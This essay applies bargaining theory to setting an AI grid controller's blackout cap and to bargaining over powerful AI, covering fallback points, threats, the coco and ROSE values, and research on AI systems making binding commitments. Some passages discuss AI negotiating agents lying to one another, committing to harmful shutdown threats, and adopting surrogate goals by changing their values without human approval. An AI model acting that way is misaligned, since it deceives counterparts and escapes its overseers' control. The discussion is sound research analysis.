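Suppose a neighbouring town with a grudge against the residents joins the grid negotiation, and its payoff is 1 minus theirs. If each party has an equal chance of choosing the cap, the operator and the town would both choose x = 0, and the residents would choose x = 1. The expected payoffs, which serve as the fallbacks, are 2/3 each for the operator and the town and 1/3 for the residents. Any gain for the residents is an equal loss for the town, so x = 0.18 is the only cap that leaves neither below its fallback. Adding the town therefore loosens the cap from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 230.

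This loss is much smaller than in Cederborg's case because the parties are negotiating over a narrow range of caps. Even if the town wins the draw, it can't impose a cap looser than 1 in 100. A negotiated specification already limits the dictator in this way, as long as the parties or a regulator fix the range before anyone can exploit it.

Dalrymple's constraint is less useful here. If the old control room is the baseline, worth 0.6 to the residents and 0.4 to the town, the constraint permits only one cap, x = 0.37, or about 1 in 540. The residents would be no better off than they are today, and the operator would get all the benefit of the new controller. If the town also disliked the AI controller itself, no cap would qualify and the old control room would stay, which would be disappointing but not catastrophic.

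Ignoring hostile preferences works well in the grid example because the parties can agree to count only each party's own power cuts and bills. The town's grudge then has no effect, and the cap returns to 1 in 1,000. A regulator can check meters and invoices, but it cannot extrapolate what the town would want after years of reflection. If strict caps raised the town's bills, those costs would count even if the town also had a grudge.

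## The worst case as the fallback point

A fallback that is terrible for everyone seems to avoid the problems with the status quo, which favours whoever is comfortable with it, and with a lottery, which favours whoever would do the most damage by winning. In the grid example, the worst case was a collapse of the whole grid, worth −1 to the operator and −3 to the residents. Using it as the fallback produced a looser cap than either of the other fallbacks, for a reason that has little to do with the grid.

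### Whose worst case

"Worst case" has at least three meanings: the outcome each party likes least, a disaster that would strike everyone, and the lowest payoff that hostile opponents could force on a party.

The fallback that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the "anti-utopia point" gives each party the lowest payoff it would get from any available option. On the grid, the operator's worst cap is x = 1 and the residents' is x = 0, so the point is (0, 0), where the first grid calculations began. This outcome can't occur, because the cap can't be the strictest and the loosest at once.

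A useless proposal can move this point, as the rat experiment did in the grant-maker's case. Suppose a consultant suggests faulty control software worth 0.5 to the operator and −2 to the residents. Both would prefer x = 0.25, but the software lowers the residents' worst payoff to −2. The Nash solution then drops from x = 0.5 to x = 0.27, and the cap loosens from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 350, so the operator has a motive to propose the software. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to count only options on the Pareto frontier, which would exclude the software. That rule would not exclude an uncapped controller worth 1.1 to the operator and −2 to the residents, since no other option is worth as much to the operator, and x would again fall to 0.27.

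In Vanessa Kosoy's bargaining scheme for a very powerful AI, the parties are all the people alive when the AI is launched, and if they fail to agree, everyone dies. Kosoy considers this a natural choice of fallback on the assumption that, without an AI built to serve human values, people will get one that kills them.

Game theory courses commonly use the payoff a party can guarantee itself against hostile opponents, often called its minimax payoff, as the fallback point. It behaves quite differently from the other two options.

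### What a terrible fallback makes possible

If the fallback is a grid collapse, both parties would accept any proposed cap, not only those they would accept under the status quo. The district with backup generators, which held out against loose caps, no longer has a reason to refuse them. An operator also gains nothing by installing an uncapped controller before the talks, because the calculation doesn't use current payoffs.

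When the worst case is the fallback point, a party gets better terms if it can cope with disaster, for example by owning a generator or a bunker. Being content with the present no longer helps. If every household owned a generator and a collapse were worth −0.5 to the residents instead of −3, the Nash cap would tighten from about 1 in 490 to about 1 in 1,300.

The catastrophe is also the right fallback only if it would really happen when talks fail. At x = 0.35 the residents get 0.57, less than the 0.6 they have with the old control room, so if the control room would stay open, they would do better to walk out. A more realistic fallback might be a 10% chance of collapse and a 90% chance that the control room stays open, which gives average payoffs of (0.08, 0.24). The Nash solution is then x = 0.54, a cap of about 1 in 1,200, compared with 1 in 1,700 when there is no danger of collapse.

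### Why the party hurt most counts least

Write the fallback as (−αr₁, −αr₂). The positive numbers r₁ and r₂ fix the ratio of the two parties' losses, and α sets how deep the losses are. The Nash product is

(u₁ + αr₁)(u₂ + αr₂) = α²r₁r₂ + α(r₂u₁ + r₁u₂) + u₁u₂

The first term is the same for every specification, so it can't affect the choice. Dividing the rest by αr₁r₂ leaves

u₁/r₁ + u₂/r₂ + u₁u₂/(αr₁r₂)

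As α grows, the last term shrinks towards zero. The parties end up maximising a weighted sum of payoffs in which each party's weight is 1 divided by the size of its loss, so the party with the most to lose from the disaster gets the smallest weight.

Szidarovszky and Forgó (2003), in *On the relation between the Nash bargaining solution and the weighting method*, proved this for any number of parties. Forgó and Fülöp (2008), in *On the implementation of the L-Nash bargaining solution in two-person bargaining games*, call the limit the L-Nash solution and trace it to a 1983 paper by Forgó. When several outcomes tie for the largest weighted sum, the limit is the tied outcome at which the weighted payoffs are closest to equal (Forgó 2019). If engineers could certify only x = 0 and x = 1, and a collapse were equally bad for both parties, every lottery between the two caps would tie and the limit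 would be a fair coin toss.

On the grid, the losses are in the ratio 1 to 3, so the limit maximises

(1 − x²) + (2x − x²)/3

which peaks at x = 0.25. In general the limit is x = r₁/(r₁ + r₂), the operator's share of the combined loss.

| Fallback (operator, residents) | Nash x | Blackout cap |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| (−1, −3) | 0.35 | about 1 in 490 |
| (−10, −30) | 0.26 | about 1 in 340 |
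| Limit as both losses grow | 0.25 | about 1 in 320 |

If the collapse were ten times as bad for the residents as for the operator, the limit would be x = 0.09, or about 1 in 150.

The reason is that the operator is more willing than the residents to risk a collapse of the negotiations. Suppose the fallback is (−1, −3) and the parties are considering x = 0.5. The operator would accept up to about a 0.57% chance of collapse to loosen x by 0.01. The residents would accept only up to about 0.27% to prevent this, because a collapse would be much worse for them. The two figures become equal, at about 0.37%, when x has fallen to 0.35.

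The same pressure can rule out a good compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe three options worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) to two parties. If the fallback is (0, 0), the Nash solution chooses the middle option for any split of bargaining weight between 30–70 and 70–30. Suppose the fallback is a disaster three times as bad for the second party as for the first. With equal weights, the solution still chooses the middle option until the losses pass 1.4 for the first party and 4.2 for the second. Once they reach 3.5 and 10.5, the first party gets its favourite option for certain.

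Even a party with very little bargaining weight can win in this way. Suppose there are only two options, and each party values its favourite at 1 and the other option at 0. One party has 1% of the weight and the other has 99%. By a condition that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive, the Nash solution is the 1% party's favourite if the fallback is worth 0 to that party and less than −99 to the other. They discuss this as a form of fanaticism, in which a moral theory determines what someone does even though they are almost certain it is false. They leave open whether real decisions would meet the condition.

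The Nash solution describes well how frightened people bargain, but it is hard to accept as a way to choose a safety specification, because it gives the loosest protection to the people most exposed to a failure. A defender could say that the residents aren't being cheated. Their −3 is measured against the range of caps under negotiation, so it means that the exact cap matters less to them, compared with avoiding a collapse, than it does to the operator, and they therefore give way on the cap.

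The parties could correct for this by giving each a bargaining weight proportional to its loss. In the limit, the two effects then cancel, so the objective becomes a plain sum of payoffs and x returns to 0.5. With losses of 1 and 3, x is still 0.57. But the parties would again need payoffs that are comparable between them.

### Bargaining twice

Kosoy first considered a single round of bargaining with extinction as the fallback. This guarantees only that nobody ends up with something worse than death. Kosoy worried that under the Nash solution, notorious people whom millions would like to see suffer might get a fate better than death but much worse than being left alone. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution looked safer because it maximizes the smallest share that anyone gets of their possible gains, although very large differences in how much people could gain might undermine this protection.

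The second version is the two-round scheme described earlier. Extinction is the fallback only in the first round, in which the AI treats everyone else's experiences as already perfect for each person. The second round starts from something people might actually want.

Kosoy expects the first round to give each person roughly a private utopia, as isolated from the others as they like. The second round allows trades. If Alice and Bob each have something in their utopia that matters little to them but horrifies the other, both give it up.

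The limiting weights still apply to the first round, however, and the second round starts from its result. Suppose two people must divide all the world's resources, and each values a share s at √s. Neither cares what the other does, so the adjustment for nosy preferences changes nothing. Extinction is worth −1 to one of them and −3 to the other. The Nash solution gives 77% of the resources to the person who minds extinction less, and this share rises towards 90% as both losses grow in proportion. There is nothing left to trade in the second round, so the split stands. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the same person 64% at the original losses, rising towards about 71%.

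The smaller share goes to someone who loves being alive and would be nearly as happy with a little as with a lot, and the larger share goes to someone who thinks life without great wealth is hardly better than death. Perhaps this division is fair, since the first person needs fewer resources, but it also rewards people for being hard to please.

### People who would choose extinction

Using the worst case as the fallback removes vetoes only if everyone dreads that outcome. Shiller's point about people who think it wrong to create new lives applies here, and also to people who put reducing suffering above everything else. If even one bargainer holds such views, there may be no outcome that everyone prefers to the fallback.

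Even one party that is indifferent to extinction gains a lot of influence. In the earlier case of ten parties, the tenth preferred a harm worth −8 to each of the other nine and 0.5 to itself. Suppose extinction is worth −10 to everyone. The Nash solution then gives the nine their favourite with no harm at all, because the tenth party wants to avoid extinction as much as they do. If extinction is instead worth 0 to the tenth party, the harm has a 12% probability, and each of the nine has an expected payoff of about −0.1. Kosoy's first round would prevent this, since the tenth party's wishes concern only other people.

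It wouldn't deal with someone who objects to the future as a whole. For such people, Kosoy suggested either leaving a few outliers out of the bargaining or applying a stronger adjustment, in which the AI also treats everything nobody observes as already perfect, so that only the person's own experiences count. Kosoy was content to apply this to people who put preventing suffering above everything and would truly stick to it, but doubted that there are many.

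Another participant in the discussion pointed out that there is no obvious way to decide who is an outlier. If the test is willingness to let the bargaining fail, it might include altruists who fear a future full of suffering, and their concern could be reasonable. The same participant expected unusual moral views to be common among clever and creative people, so better education or more reflection wouldn't necessarily eliminate those views. I think this is the most serious problem with extinction as a fallback, because the scheme's main attraction was that nobody would hold out.

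### How bad would it be?

The numbers for a catastrophe are hard to check. The residents' −3 depends on which gambles involving a grid collapse they would accept. Few people could say this with confidence, and there is no record of residents making such choices. If the right figure were −30 and the operator's were still −1, the Nash solution would be x = 0.06 and the cap about 1 in 130.

The residents would do better to understate their fear. If they could convince the operator that a collapse is worth only −1 to them, x would rise to 0.5. The operator has the same incentive, since claiming that a collapse is worth 0 to it would lower x to 0.22. The more persuasively safety campaigners describe a blackout as unbearable, the weaker their bargaining position becomes, because the rule measures gains from the worst possible blackout.

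Setting bargaining weights in proportion to losses would reverse the incentive, giving the residents a reason to exaggerate. If they then claimed −30 instead of −3, the cap would tighten from about 1 in 1,400 to about 1 in 1,700.

Kosoy proposed giving each person a virtual "AI lawyer" that bargains as well as possible on their behalf. Nobody would have a reason to lie to their own lawyer, and skilful negotiators would have no advantage. But a critic noted that the lawyers could still lie to one another. A lawyer could claim that its client considers some tolerable outcomes worse than death, which would rule those outcomes out and leave ones the client likes better. If enough lawyers did this, no possible agreement would remain. Each would exaggerate until the gain from a slightly bigger lie no longer justified the added risk, so the chance that everyone dies would be above zero. If the lawyers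 knew that failure would lead to something milder than everyone's death, they would lie more.

Kosoy conceded that the idea was not very satisfactory and listed alternatives, such as reliable lie detectors or learning people's values from records made before they had any reason to mislead the AI. The last option is easier for an electricity regulator, which can look at what households and companies paid for insurance and backup power before the talks began.

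### What a party can guarantee itself

A party's minimax payoff is the most it can secure when everyone else is trying to hurt it. Suppose that, if the grid talks fail, the operator chooses between the old control room and an uncapped controller, and the residents choose whether to sue. The payoffs, again written as (operator, residents), are:

| | Residents don't sue | Residents sue |
|---|---|---|
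| Old control room | (0.2, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.5) |
| Uncapped controller | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.4) |

The operator can be sure of a payoff of 0.3 by running the uncapped controller, and the residents can be sure of 0.4 by suing. With (0.3, 0.4) as the fallback, the Nash bargaining solution is x = 0.53, a cap of about 1 in 1,100. If the residents can't afford a lawsuit, the operator's guarantee rises to 0.8, the residents' falls to 0.1, and the cap loosens to about 1 in 340.

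The minimax payoff can serve as a fallback without any estimate of how bad a collapse would be, and it is never lower than a party's worst possible outcome. But it depends on what each party can do alone, so it brings back the inequalities that a shared catastrophe leaves out. In a negotiation over very powerful AI, a state with an army or a company with its own data centres could guarantee itself a substantial payoff, while an ordinary person facing everyone else's hostility could guarantee little better than death.

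The worst-case fallback point also depends on hostile moves that nobody would want to make. Suppose the operator could shut the grid down entirely, which would be worth −0.5 to itself and −1 to the residents whether or not they sued. The operator has no reason to do this, but the residents' guarantee still falls to −1 while the operator's stays at 0.3. The cap then loosens from about 1 in 1,100 to about 1 in 380.

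Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes a related construction in which each party names the strategy it will follow if talks fail, and the fallback is the outcome of those strategies. If the operator named the shutdown, its own fallback would also drop to −0.5, and the Nash cap would be about 1 in 750. That cap is tighter than the minimax version's but looser than 1 in 1,100, so the operator would gain by naming a shutdown that it would hate to carry out.

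## Threats that change the fallback point

A threat here means a commitment to act harmfully if talks fail, made in order to worsen the other side's fallback. For example, an operator makes a threat when it commits to a shutdown that it would hate to carry out. A party that leaves the talks to pursue its own best option isn't making a threat, even if its departure hurts the others.

Nash's 1950 theory took the fallback point as given. In "Two-Person Cooperative Games" (1953), he let the parties choose it. Each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and the two commitments together determine the fallback. The parties then settle on the Nash solution measured from that point. Foreseeing this, each party picks the commitment that will get it the best agreement, even if it would regret carrying that commitment out.

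Suppose the operator owns an AI controller that nobody has verified. Because of constant faults and repairs, running it would be worth only 0.1 to the operator. It would also be worth 0.1 to the residents. The operator would rather keep the old control room. But if it commits to running the unverified controller when talks fail, the fallback moves from (0.2, 0.6) to (0.1, 0.1). The Nash x falls from 0.62 to 0.50, and the cap loosens from 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 1,000. The operator's payoff rises from 0.62 to 0.75, and the residents' falls from 0.86 to 0.75. Compared with keeping the old control room, carrying out the threat would lower the operator's payoff by 0.1 and the residents' by 0.5.

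### When the parties can pay each other

The theory is simplest when payoffs work like money, so that one party can hand the other a unit of payoff at no loss. Let T be the largest total that any agreement can produce, and let t₁ and t₂ be the fallback payoffs. An agreement then creates a gain of T − t₁ − t₂. If the parties split it equally, the first gets

t₁ + (T − t₁ − t₂)/2 = T/2 + (t₁ − t₂)/2

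The first party gets half the total plus half the amount by which its fallback exceeds the second party's, and the second party gets the rest. Kalai and Kalai (2011) point out in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* that the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions all give this split. The three solutions agree because, with side payments, the frontier is a straight line on which one party's loss equals the other's gain.

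T doesn't depend on what anyone threatens, so the first party wants t₁ − t₂ to be as large as possible and the second wants it to be as small as possible. This makes the threat stage a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If the parties have finitely many options and may randomise, the game has a definite value, which each side can secure whatever the other does. A party gains from a threat whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more than itself.

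The residents can make threats too. Suppose they could commit to blocking permits for new power lines. The fallback payoffs, written as (operator, residents), would be:

| | Residents don't block | Residents block |
|---|---|---|
| Old control room | (0.2, 0.6) | (−0.2, 0.5) |
| Unverified controller | (0.1, 0.1) | (−0.3, 0) |

Suppose also that a unit of payoff is worth the same sum of money to both parties. The total payoff is highest at x = 0.5, where it is 1.5. Without threats, the operator gets 0.55 and the residents get 0.95, so the operator pays them 0.2. If only the operator makes its threat, it pays nothing and each side gets 0.75. If the residents respond with their own threat, the operator's fallback is 0.3 below theirs, so the operator gets 0.6 and the residents get 0.9. Both threats are worth making because each would make the other side lose at least four times as much as the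 party making it.

Threats change the cap only if the parties can't pay each other. With side payments, the cap stays at 1 in 1,000 and threats change who pays whom. Without them, when both parties make their threats, the fallback is (−0.3, 0) and the Nash x is 0.55, a cap of about 1 in 1,300. The operator does better than at x = 0.62, but a breakdown would now be worse for both parties, leaving the operator 0.5 and the residents 0.6 below their payoffs with the old control room.

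Threats can also leave a party worse off than it would have been with no agreement and no threats, as Treutlein shows for the Nash solution. Suppose the unverified controller were worth −1 to the residents instead of 0.1, and the residents had no threat of their own. The Nash x would be 0.34, a cap of about 1 in 470, and the residents would get 0.56, less than the 0.6 they would have had if the operator had kept the old control room.

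### Whether the residents should believe it

Nash's model assumes that commitments bind. If the talks collapsed, however, the operator would get 0.2 from the old control room and 0.1 from the unverified controller, and the residents know this. To make its threat to use the unverified controller credible, the operator has to make the old control room unavailable or less attractive. For example, it could sell the control room's equipment or sign a contract that imposes a large penalty for backing down.

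A threat can work even if the other party doubts it. If the residents see a 50% chance that the operator would carry out its threat, and both parties bargain from the average fallback, the Nash x is 0.55. The operator's payoff is then 0.70, about 60% of the way from 0.62 to 0.75.

The operator's threat might also wreck the talks. If the parties would certainly reach a deal without threats, the operator gains from making the threat only if the chance of a deal stays above about 79%, since 0.79 × 0.75 + 0.21 × 0.1 is roughly 0.62.

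The residents could therefore defend themselves by announcing that they will accept the looser cap with a probability of just under 79% and otherwise let the talks fail. The operator would then have no reason to threaten them, and if it did so anyway, they would still usually reach a deal. Yudkowsky has suggested a similar response to someone who demands 60% of a sum that you think should be split equally. He suggests that you should accept with a probability slightly below five in six, so that the demand earns them slightly less than half on average.

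The defence is also a commitment, with the same weakness as the threat. Once the operator has made its threat, the residents would get 0.75 by accepting for certain and only about 0.62 on average by following their policy. The policy benefits them only if the operator believes in advance that they will follow it.

### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai turned the formula for money-like payoffs into a general value for two-party games, which they call the coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive". Let A and B be the payoffs to the two parties for each combination of actions. Any game splits into two parts:

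A = (A + B)/2 + (A − B)/2

B = (A + B)/2 − (A − B)/2

In the first part, the parties have identical payoffs, so they should choose whatever gives the largest total. The second part is a zero-sum game. The coco value gives each party its best result in the first part plus its value in the zero-sum game.

In their example, two hot-dog vendors choose each day between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1. If they go to the same place, they share the customers equally.

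| | Second at the airport | Second at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| First at the airport | ($120, $40) | ($240, $200) |
| First at the beach | ($600, $80) | ($300, $100) |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach and earn $400 in total. Their best total is $680, with the first vendor at the beach and the second at the airport, so each gets $340 from the cooperative part. In the zero-sum part, both do best at the beach, where half the difference between their earnings is $100 in the first vendor's favor. The first vendor's value is therefore $440 and the second's is $240. To reach these values, the first vendor works at the beach and pays the second $160 to work at the airport.

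Kalai and Kalai prove that only this value meets five conditions:

- The parties get the largest possible total.
- A party that earns more than the other under every combination of actions gets more.
- Adding a fixed sum to one party's payoffs adds the same sum to its value.
- An option that only mixes existing options changes nothing.
- A party never loses by gaining an extra option.

The value requires binding agreements, side payments and risk-neutral parties. It doesn't apply to residents who wouldn't accept any sum of money for a higher chance of a blackout.

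With more than two parties, groups can also make threats. In the extension associated with the economist John Harsanyi, each possible group threatens everyone outside it, and a party's value depends on what it adds to the groups it could join. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) traces the key idea to Nash's 1953 paper.

### Rewarding nastier threats

Neither vendor's fallback in the hot-dog example is really a threat, because both would go to the beach anyway. In other games, the coco value rewards a party just for being able to hurt the other. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes a party that acquires an option it doesn't care about but that the other party would pay $1,000 to avoid. The option widens the difference between the fallbacks by $1,000, so it entitles the party to $500. If everyone bargained this way, everyone would have a reason to invent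 worse ways to hurt people. This incentive is a problem even for someone who doesn't share John Rawls's objection that threat advantage has nothing to do with justice.

Diffractor blames the problem of threats on the condition that having an extra option never hurts a party. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If your car was built without a steering wheel, a sensible opponent will swerve. If someone then installs a wheel, the opponent can demand that you swerve some of the time, so the extra option has hurt you. Similarly, you might pay someone who had no alternative to a harmful action, but that doesn't mean you should pay someone who chose it.

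One alternative is to require each party's fallback action to be its best response to the other's, so that neither would regret its choice if talks failed. In the grid example, the operator does better with the old control room whether or not the residents block permits, and the residents do better without blocking, whichever control room the operator runs. The fallback would return to (0.2, 0.6), and x to 0.62. But many games have several pairs of mutual best responses, and in Chicken these pairs favour different drivers. Diffractor lets the parties coordinate their fallbacks with a shared random signal, which makes the set of possible fallbacks easier to calculate but doesn't determine which one to use. With more than two parties, it is also unclear which groups would form after a breakdown.

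A commenter pointed out that this rule rewards parties for changing their preferences before the talks. An operator could appoint a manager who sincerely prefers the unverified controller, and the threat to use it would then count as a best response. The commenter didn't think this was a strong objection, since the coco value doesn't encourage honesty about preferences either. They suggested setting the fallback point at whatever actually happens when bargaining fails. The parties seldom observe this, because they usually avoid the conflict, so they would have to estimate it from negotiations that did break down. For the grid, these might be disputes between other operators and their customers.

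### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, for "random-order surplus extraction", which is much less sensitive to threats. It also starts from two parties who can pay each other. A coin toss decides who moves first. The first party chooses an action and pays the second just enough to make it maximize their combined payoff instead of its own. The second party gets the rest of the highest possible combined payoff. Each party's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two orders.

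Suppose residents must decide whether to approve a new power line. Approval is worth £10 million to the operator and £4 million to the residents. Refusal is worth £4 million to the operator and £6 million to the residents. If the operator moves first, it pays the residents £2 million to approve, which leaves it with £8 million and them with £6 million. The result is the same if the residents move first, because they can secure the £6 million that refusal gives them, and the operator gets the remaining £8 million of the £14 million total.

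The operator could make either of two threats, neither of which would cost it anything. It could threaten to do the residents £20 million of harm whatever they decide, or only if they refuse.

| Operator's threat | Coco value (operator, residents) | ROSE value (operator, residents) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (£6m, £8m) | (£8m, £6m) |
| Harm whatever the residents decide | (£16m, −£2m) | (£8m, £6m) |
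| Harm only if they refuse | (£10m, £4m) | (£9m, £5m) |

The first threat raises the operator's coco value by half of the harm. It doesn't affect the ROSE value, because it makes approval and refusal worse by the same amount, so the price of approval is still £2 million. The second threat does affect the ROSE value, because the residents now approve without payment when the operator moves first. The operator gets £10 million in that case and £8 million when the residents move first, so its ROSE value is the average, £9 million. Increasing the harm from £20 million to £2 billion wouldn't raise that value further.

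When nobody makes a threat, the operator gets all of the £4 million in extra value that the residents' approval creates under the ROSE value. This is odd, because by the same reasoning a baker would get almost nothing for a loaf that he has already baked and can't use.

Diffractor also extends the ROSE value to bargaining without side payments, where the fallback matters only because it limits the most each party could demand. On the grid, a fallback of (0, 0) and a collapse worth (−1, −3) both lead to x = 0.5, so the residents' greater fear of a collapse no longer weakens their position as it did under the Nash solution. The operator's original threat still works, however. With the old control room as the fallback, x is 0.60, and the threat to run the unverified controller lowers it to 0.50, because the residents lose the fallback that limited what the operator could demand.

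### AI systems that commit in advance

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between advanced AI systems, accepts that threats may happen and tries to limit the damage when they fail. AI systems might be able to make commitments that people can't, such as by deploying subagents whose instructions others can inspect. This could help them cooperate, but it could also lock them into conflict. For example, two AI systems might each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either has time to verify the other's commitment.

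Its research agenda focuses on safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. These are changes to the way parties bargain that leave everyone at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair, and the changes are meant not to affect their bargaining power.

A **surrogate goal** redirects threats towards something harmless. Suppose the residents' negotiating AI system is designed to care about a worthless digital token as well as about blackouts, and to give in to threats against the token as readily as to threats of blackouts. The operator would lose 0.09 by destroying the token, slightly less than the 0.1 it would lose by running the unverified controller, so it threatens the token instead. If the talks succeed, the operator still gets a cap of about 1 in 1,000. If they fail, the old control room keeps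 running and the residents keep their 0.6.

If the AI system set its demands when it already knew that threats against it would be harmless, it might ask for more, and the operator would have less reason to cooperate. The agenda therefore suggests that the system may have to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitment. Ordinary safety rules could prevent this. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, and the agenda proposes an exception for surrogate goals when nobody is available to ask. A verifier would then need a way to distinguish a surrogate goal from any other change of values, which seems hard to specify.

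In **simulated conflict**, parties settle a dispute by forecasting a fight instead of having one. For example, two states could avoid a war over a territory by holding a lottery in which each state's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton note in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that the states might disagree about the lottery, with one insisting on odds that match its chance of winning and the other on a fair coin. The original bargaining problem then returns in a milder form.

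**Renegotiation** lets the parties keep their original demands but adds a second step if those demands clash. It fits the model DiGiovanni published in June 2026 in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. Before a certain time, each AI system can commit to limits on how it will bargain, prepare, or choose what to learn about the other's commitments. It might even refuse to look at them, so that the other gains nothing by committing first. Afterwards, each knows the program the other will follow. They state their demands and what they will do if the talks fail, then carry out those plans if the demands are incompatible. The model covers disputes over compute, legal settlements, and the specification of a successor that the AI systems train together.

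Suppose two AI systems, one acting for the operator and one for the residents, are training the controller that will run the grid. The operator's system has committed to accept nothing stricter than x = 0.4, and the residents' system to accept nothing looser than x = 0.6. The operator's system has also committed to shut down the grid if its demand isn't met, which would be worth −1 to the operator and −3 to the residents. Without renegotiation, the shutdown happens. If the systems can renegotiate, they still make the same demands, but when they detect the conflict they agree to keep the old control room instead, which is worth 0.2 to the operator and 0.6 to the residents.

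The residents' system might still refuse to take part, because a milder breakdown could encourage the operator's system to demand more. Suppose the residents' system would accept x = 0.4 with a probability of 90% and x = 0.2 with a probability of 80%. If a breakdown means a shutdown, the operator's expected payoff is 0.66 from proposing x = 0.4 and 0.57 from proposing x = 0.2, so its system proposes x = 0.4. If a breakdown means returning to the old control room, the expected payoffs are 0.78 and 0.81, so its system proposes x = 0.2. The milder breakdown therefore loosens the proposed cap from about 1 in 630 to 1 in 250.

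The agenda's remedy is for each AI system to make the same demands it would have made if the other had refused to renegotiate. A stricter version asks for the demands it would have made if it had known of the refusal beforehand. For example, an AI system might demand 60% whether or not its counterpart agrees to renegotiate, which satisfies the first version, but fail the stricter one because it would have demanded only 50% if it had expected a refusal. The Center on Long-Term Risk hasn't settled whether the stricter version is necessary.

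### What the guarantee covers

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2025, first released in 2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé ask when self-interested parties would choose renegotiation. Each party submits a computer program that can read the other program's code before acting. In their example, two AI assistants must agree on a time for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both get 0. This can happen because each may believe that the other will give way, so both insist on their favourite slot.

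In the proposed procedure, each program specifies a set of outcomes it would accept instead of the clash, which can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap that neither party can improve on without hurting the other. The main theorem states that, under certain assumptions, each party is willing to use a program of this kind that guarantees it at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the example, that payoff is 1 for both parties, the value of the third slot.

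A party can include this outcome without giving the other side a reason to hold out, because the other side gets no more from it than it would by surrendering completely. If the party offered anything more generous, the other side might refuse to concede in order to get it. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that self-interest alone can't guarantee more than this.

On the grid, the lowest efficient payoff is 0 for both parties, since each gets 0 from the other's favourite cap. The guarantee would therefore prevent a shutdown worth (−1, −3). It would still allow the unverified controller, which leaves both parties with 0.1, so milder threats can still loosen the cap.

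The proof assumes that the programs are readable and fully credible, that the parties submit them independently and at the same time, and that everyone knows everyone's payoffs. It assumes that a party choosing between two programs that seem equally good picks the one that accepts more outcomes. Each party must also believe that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend this last assumption by arguing that the additional outcomes never make one party better off at the other's expense, so neither has a reason to retaliate.

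The Center on Long-Term Risk has since questioned some of this. An AI system that fears exploitation might react only to crude facts about its counterparts, such as whether they renegotiate at all, and bargain harder against those that do. The published procedure also offers its consolation outcome to any program of the right type, including aggressive ones, which invites exploitation. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, but according to the agenda, the Center's researchers still have to confirm that formally. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument still holds when one party commits before the other, but they need to check this too.

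### Fallbacks that a threat can't move

None of these methods stops the operator from gaining by its threat against the old control room. Preventing that requires a fallback the operator can't change. The random-dictator lottery seems to qualify, and so does a legal rule, such as an order to keep the old control room running.

Both work only if a failure of talks would really trigger them. In the version where the unverified controller is worth −1 to the residents, if the lottery would certainly take place, the Nash solution is x = 0.5 and the threat to run the controller is irrelevant. If the residents expect the regulator to hold the lottery only half the time, and the operator to run its controller otherwise, the fallback is (0.3, −0.25), the Nash x drops to 0.39, and the cap loosens to about 1 in 590. The regulator might well hesitate to hold the lottery, since the result could force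 it to impose a cap of 1 in 100. An automatic lottery on a published date would be more convincing than one that an official has to order.

A law can also make the threat unprofitable by penalising anyone who carries it out. If the parties can pay each other, a fine of 0.4 for running an unverified controller is enough in the original example, because the operator would then lose 0.5 by carrying out its threat, as much as the residents would. If the operator had to pay the money to the residents as compensation, 0.2 would be enough, because each payment would lower one fallback and raise the other. If the parties could not pay each other, the fine would have to be about 0.71 to keep x at 0.62. A smaller fine could still deter the operator if it made the residents doubt the threat.

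A threatened penalty changes the fallback point only if it can still be enforced after talks break down. An electricity regulator can usually collect a fine, but two states bargaining over a powerful AI system may have no higher authority to enforce a penalty. Their fallback is then whatever each can credibly commit to do if talks fail.

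## Outside options: when a party can leave the talks

A party that can do well elsewhere can credibly threaten to leave the talks, because leaving is in its own interest. If it threatened harm instead, it would have to convince the others that it would do something it would later regret. An operator might sell its grid, for example, or a developer might build its own AI system rather than share one. Negotiators call the best such alternative a BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). *PieArena* (2026), which tests how well AI agents negotiate, treats the BATNA as a floor on any deal.

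The fallback point should reflect what pushes the parties to settle, which is usually what they receive while the talks stall. Economists often used each party's BATNA instead, and *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) explained why this can give the wrong answer. What a party could get by leaving sets the least it will accept but doesn't otherwise affect the deal.

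### Waiting and leaving

The argument uses a model of haggling in which two parties, A and B, divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other accepts or refuses and makes the next proposal. Suppose the pie loses 1% of its value with each refusal. If the proposer can expect a share v, the other party will accept anything worth at least 0.99v, which is what it would get by refusing and proposing next. The proposer therefore keeps v = 1 − 0.99v, which gives v ≈ 0.5025. As the delay between offers shrinks, the split approaches one half each.

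If A can leave the talks for an outside option worth 0.3, the split doesn't change. When B offers A slightly less than half, A can accept, wait or leave. Waiting is worth about 0.5, so A would never choose to leave, and B knows this. If the option is worth 0.6, A would leave rather than accept half, so B has to offer 0.6 and has no reason to offer more.

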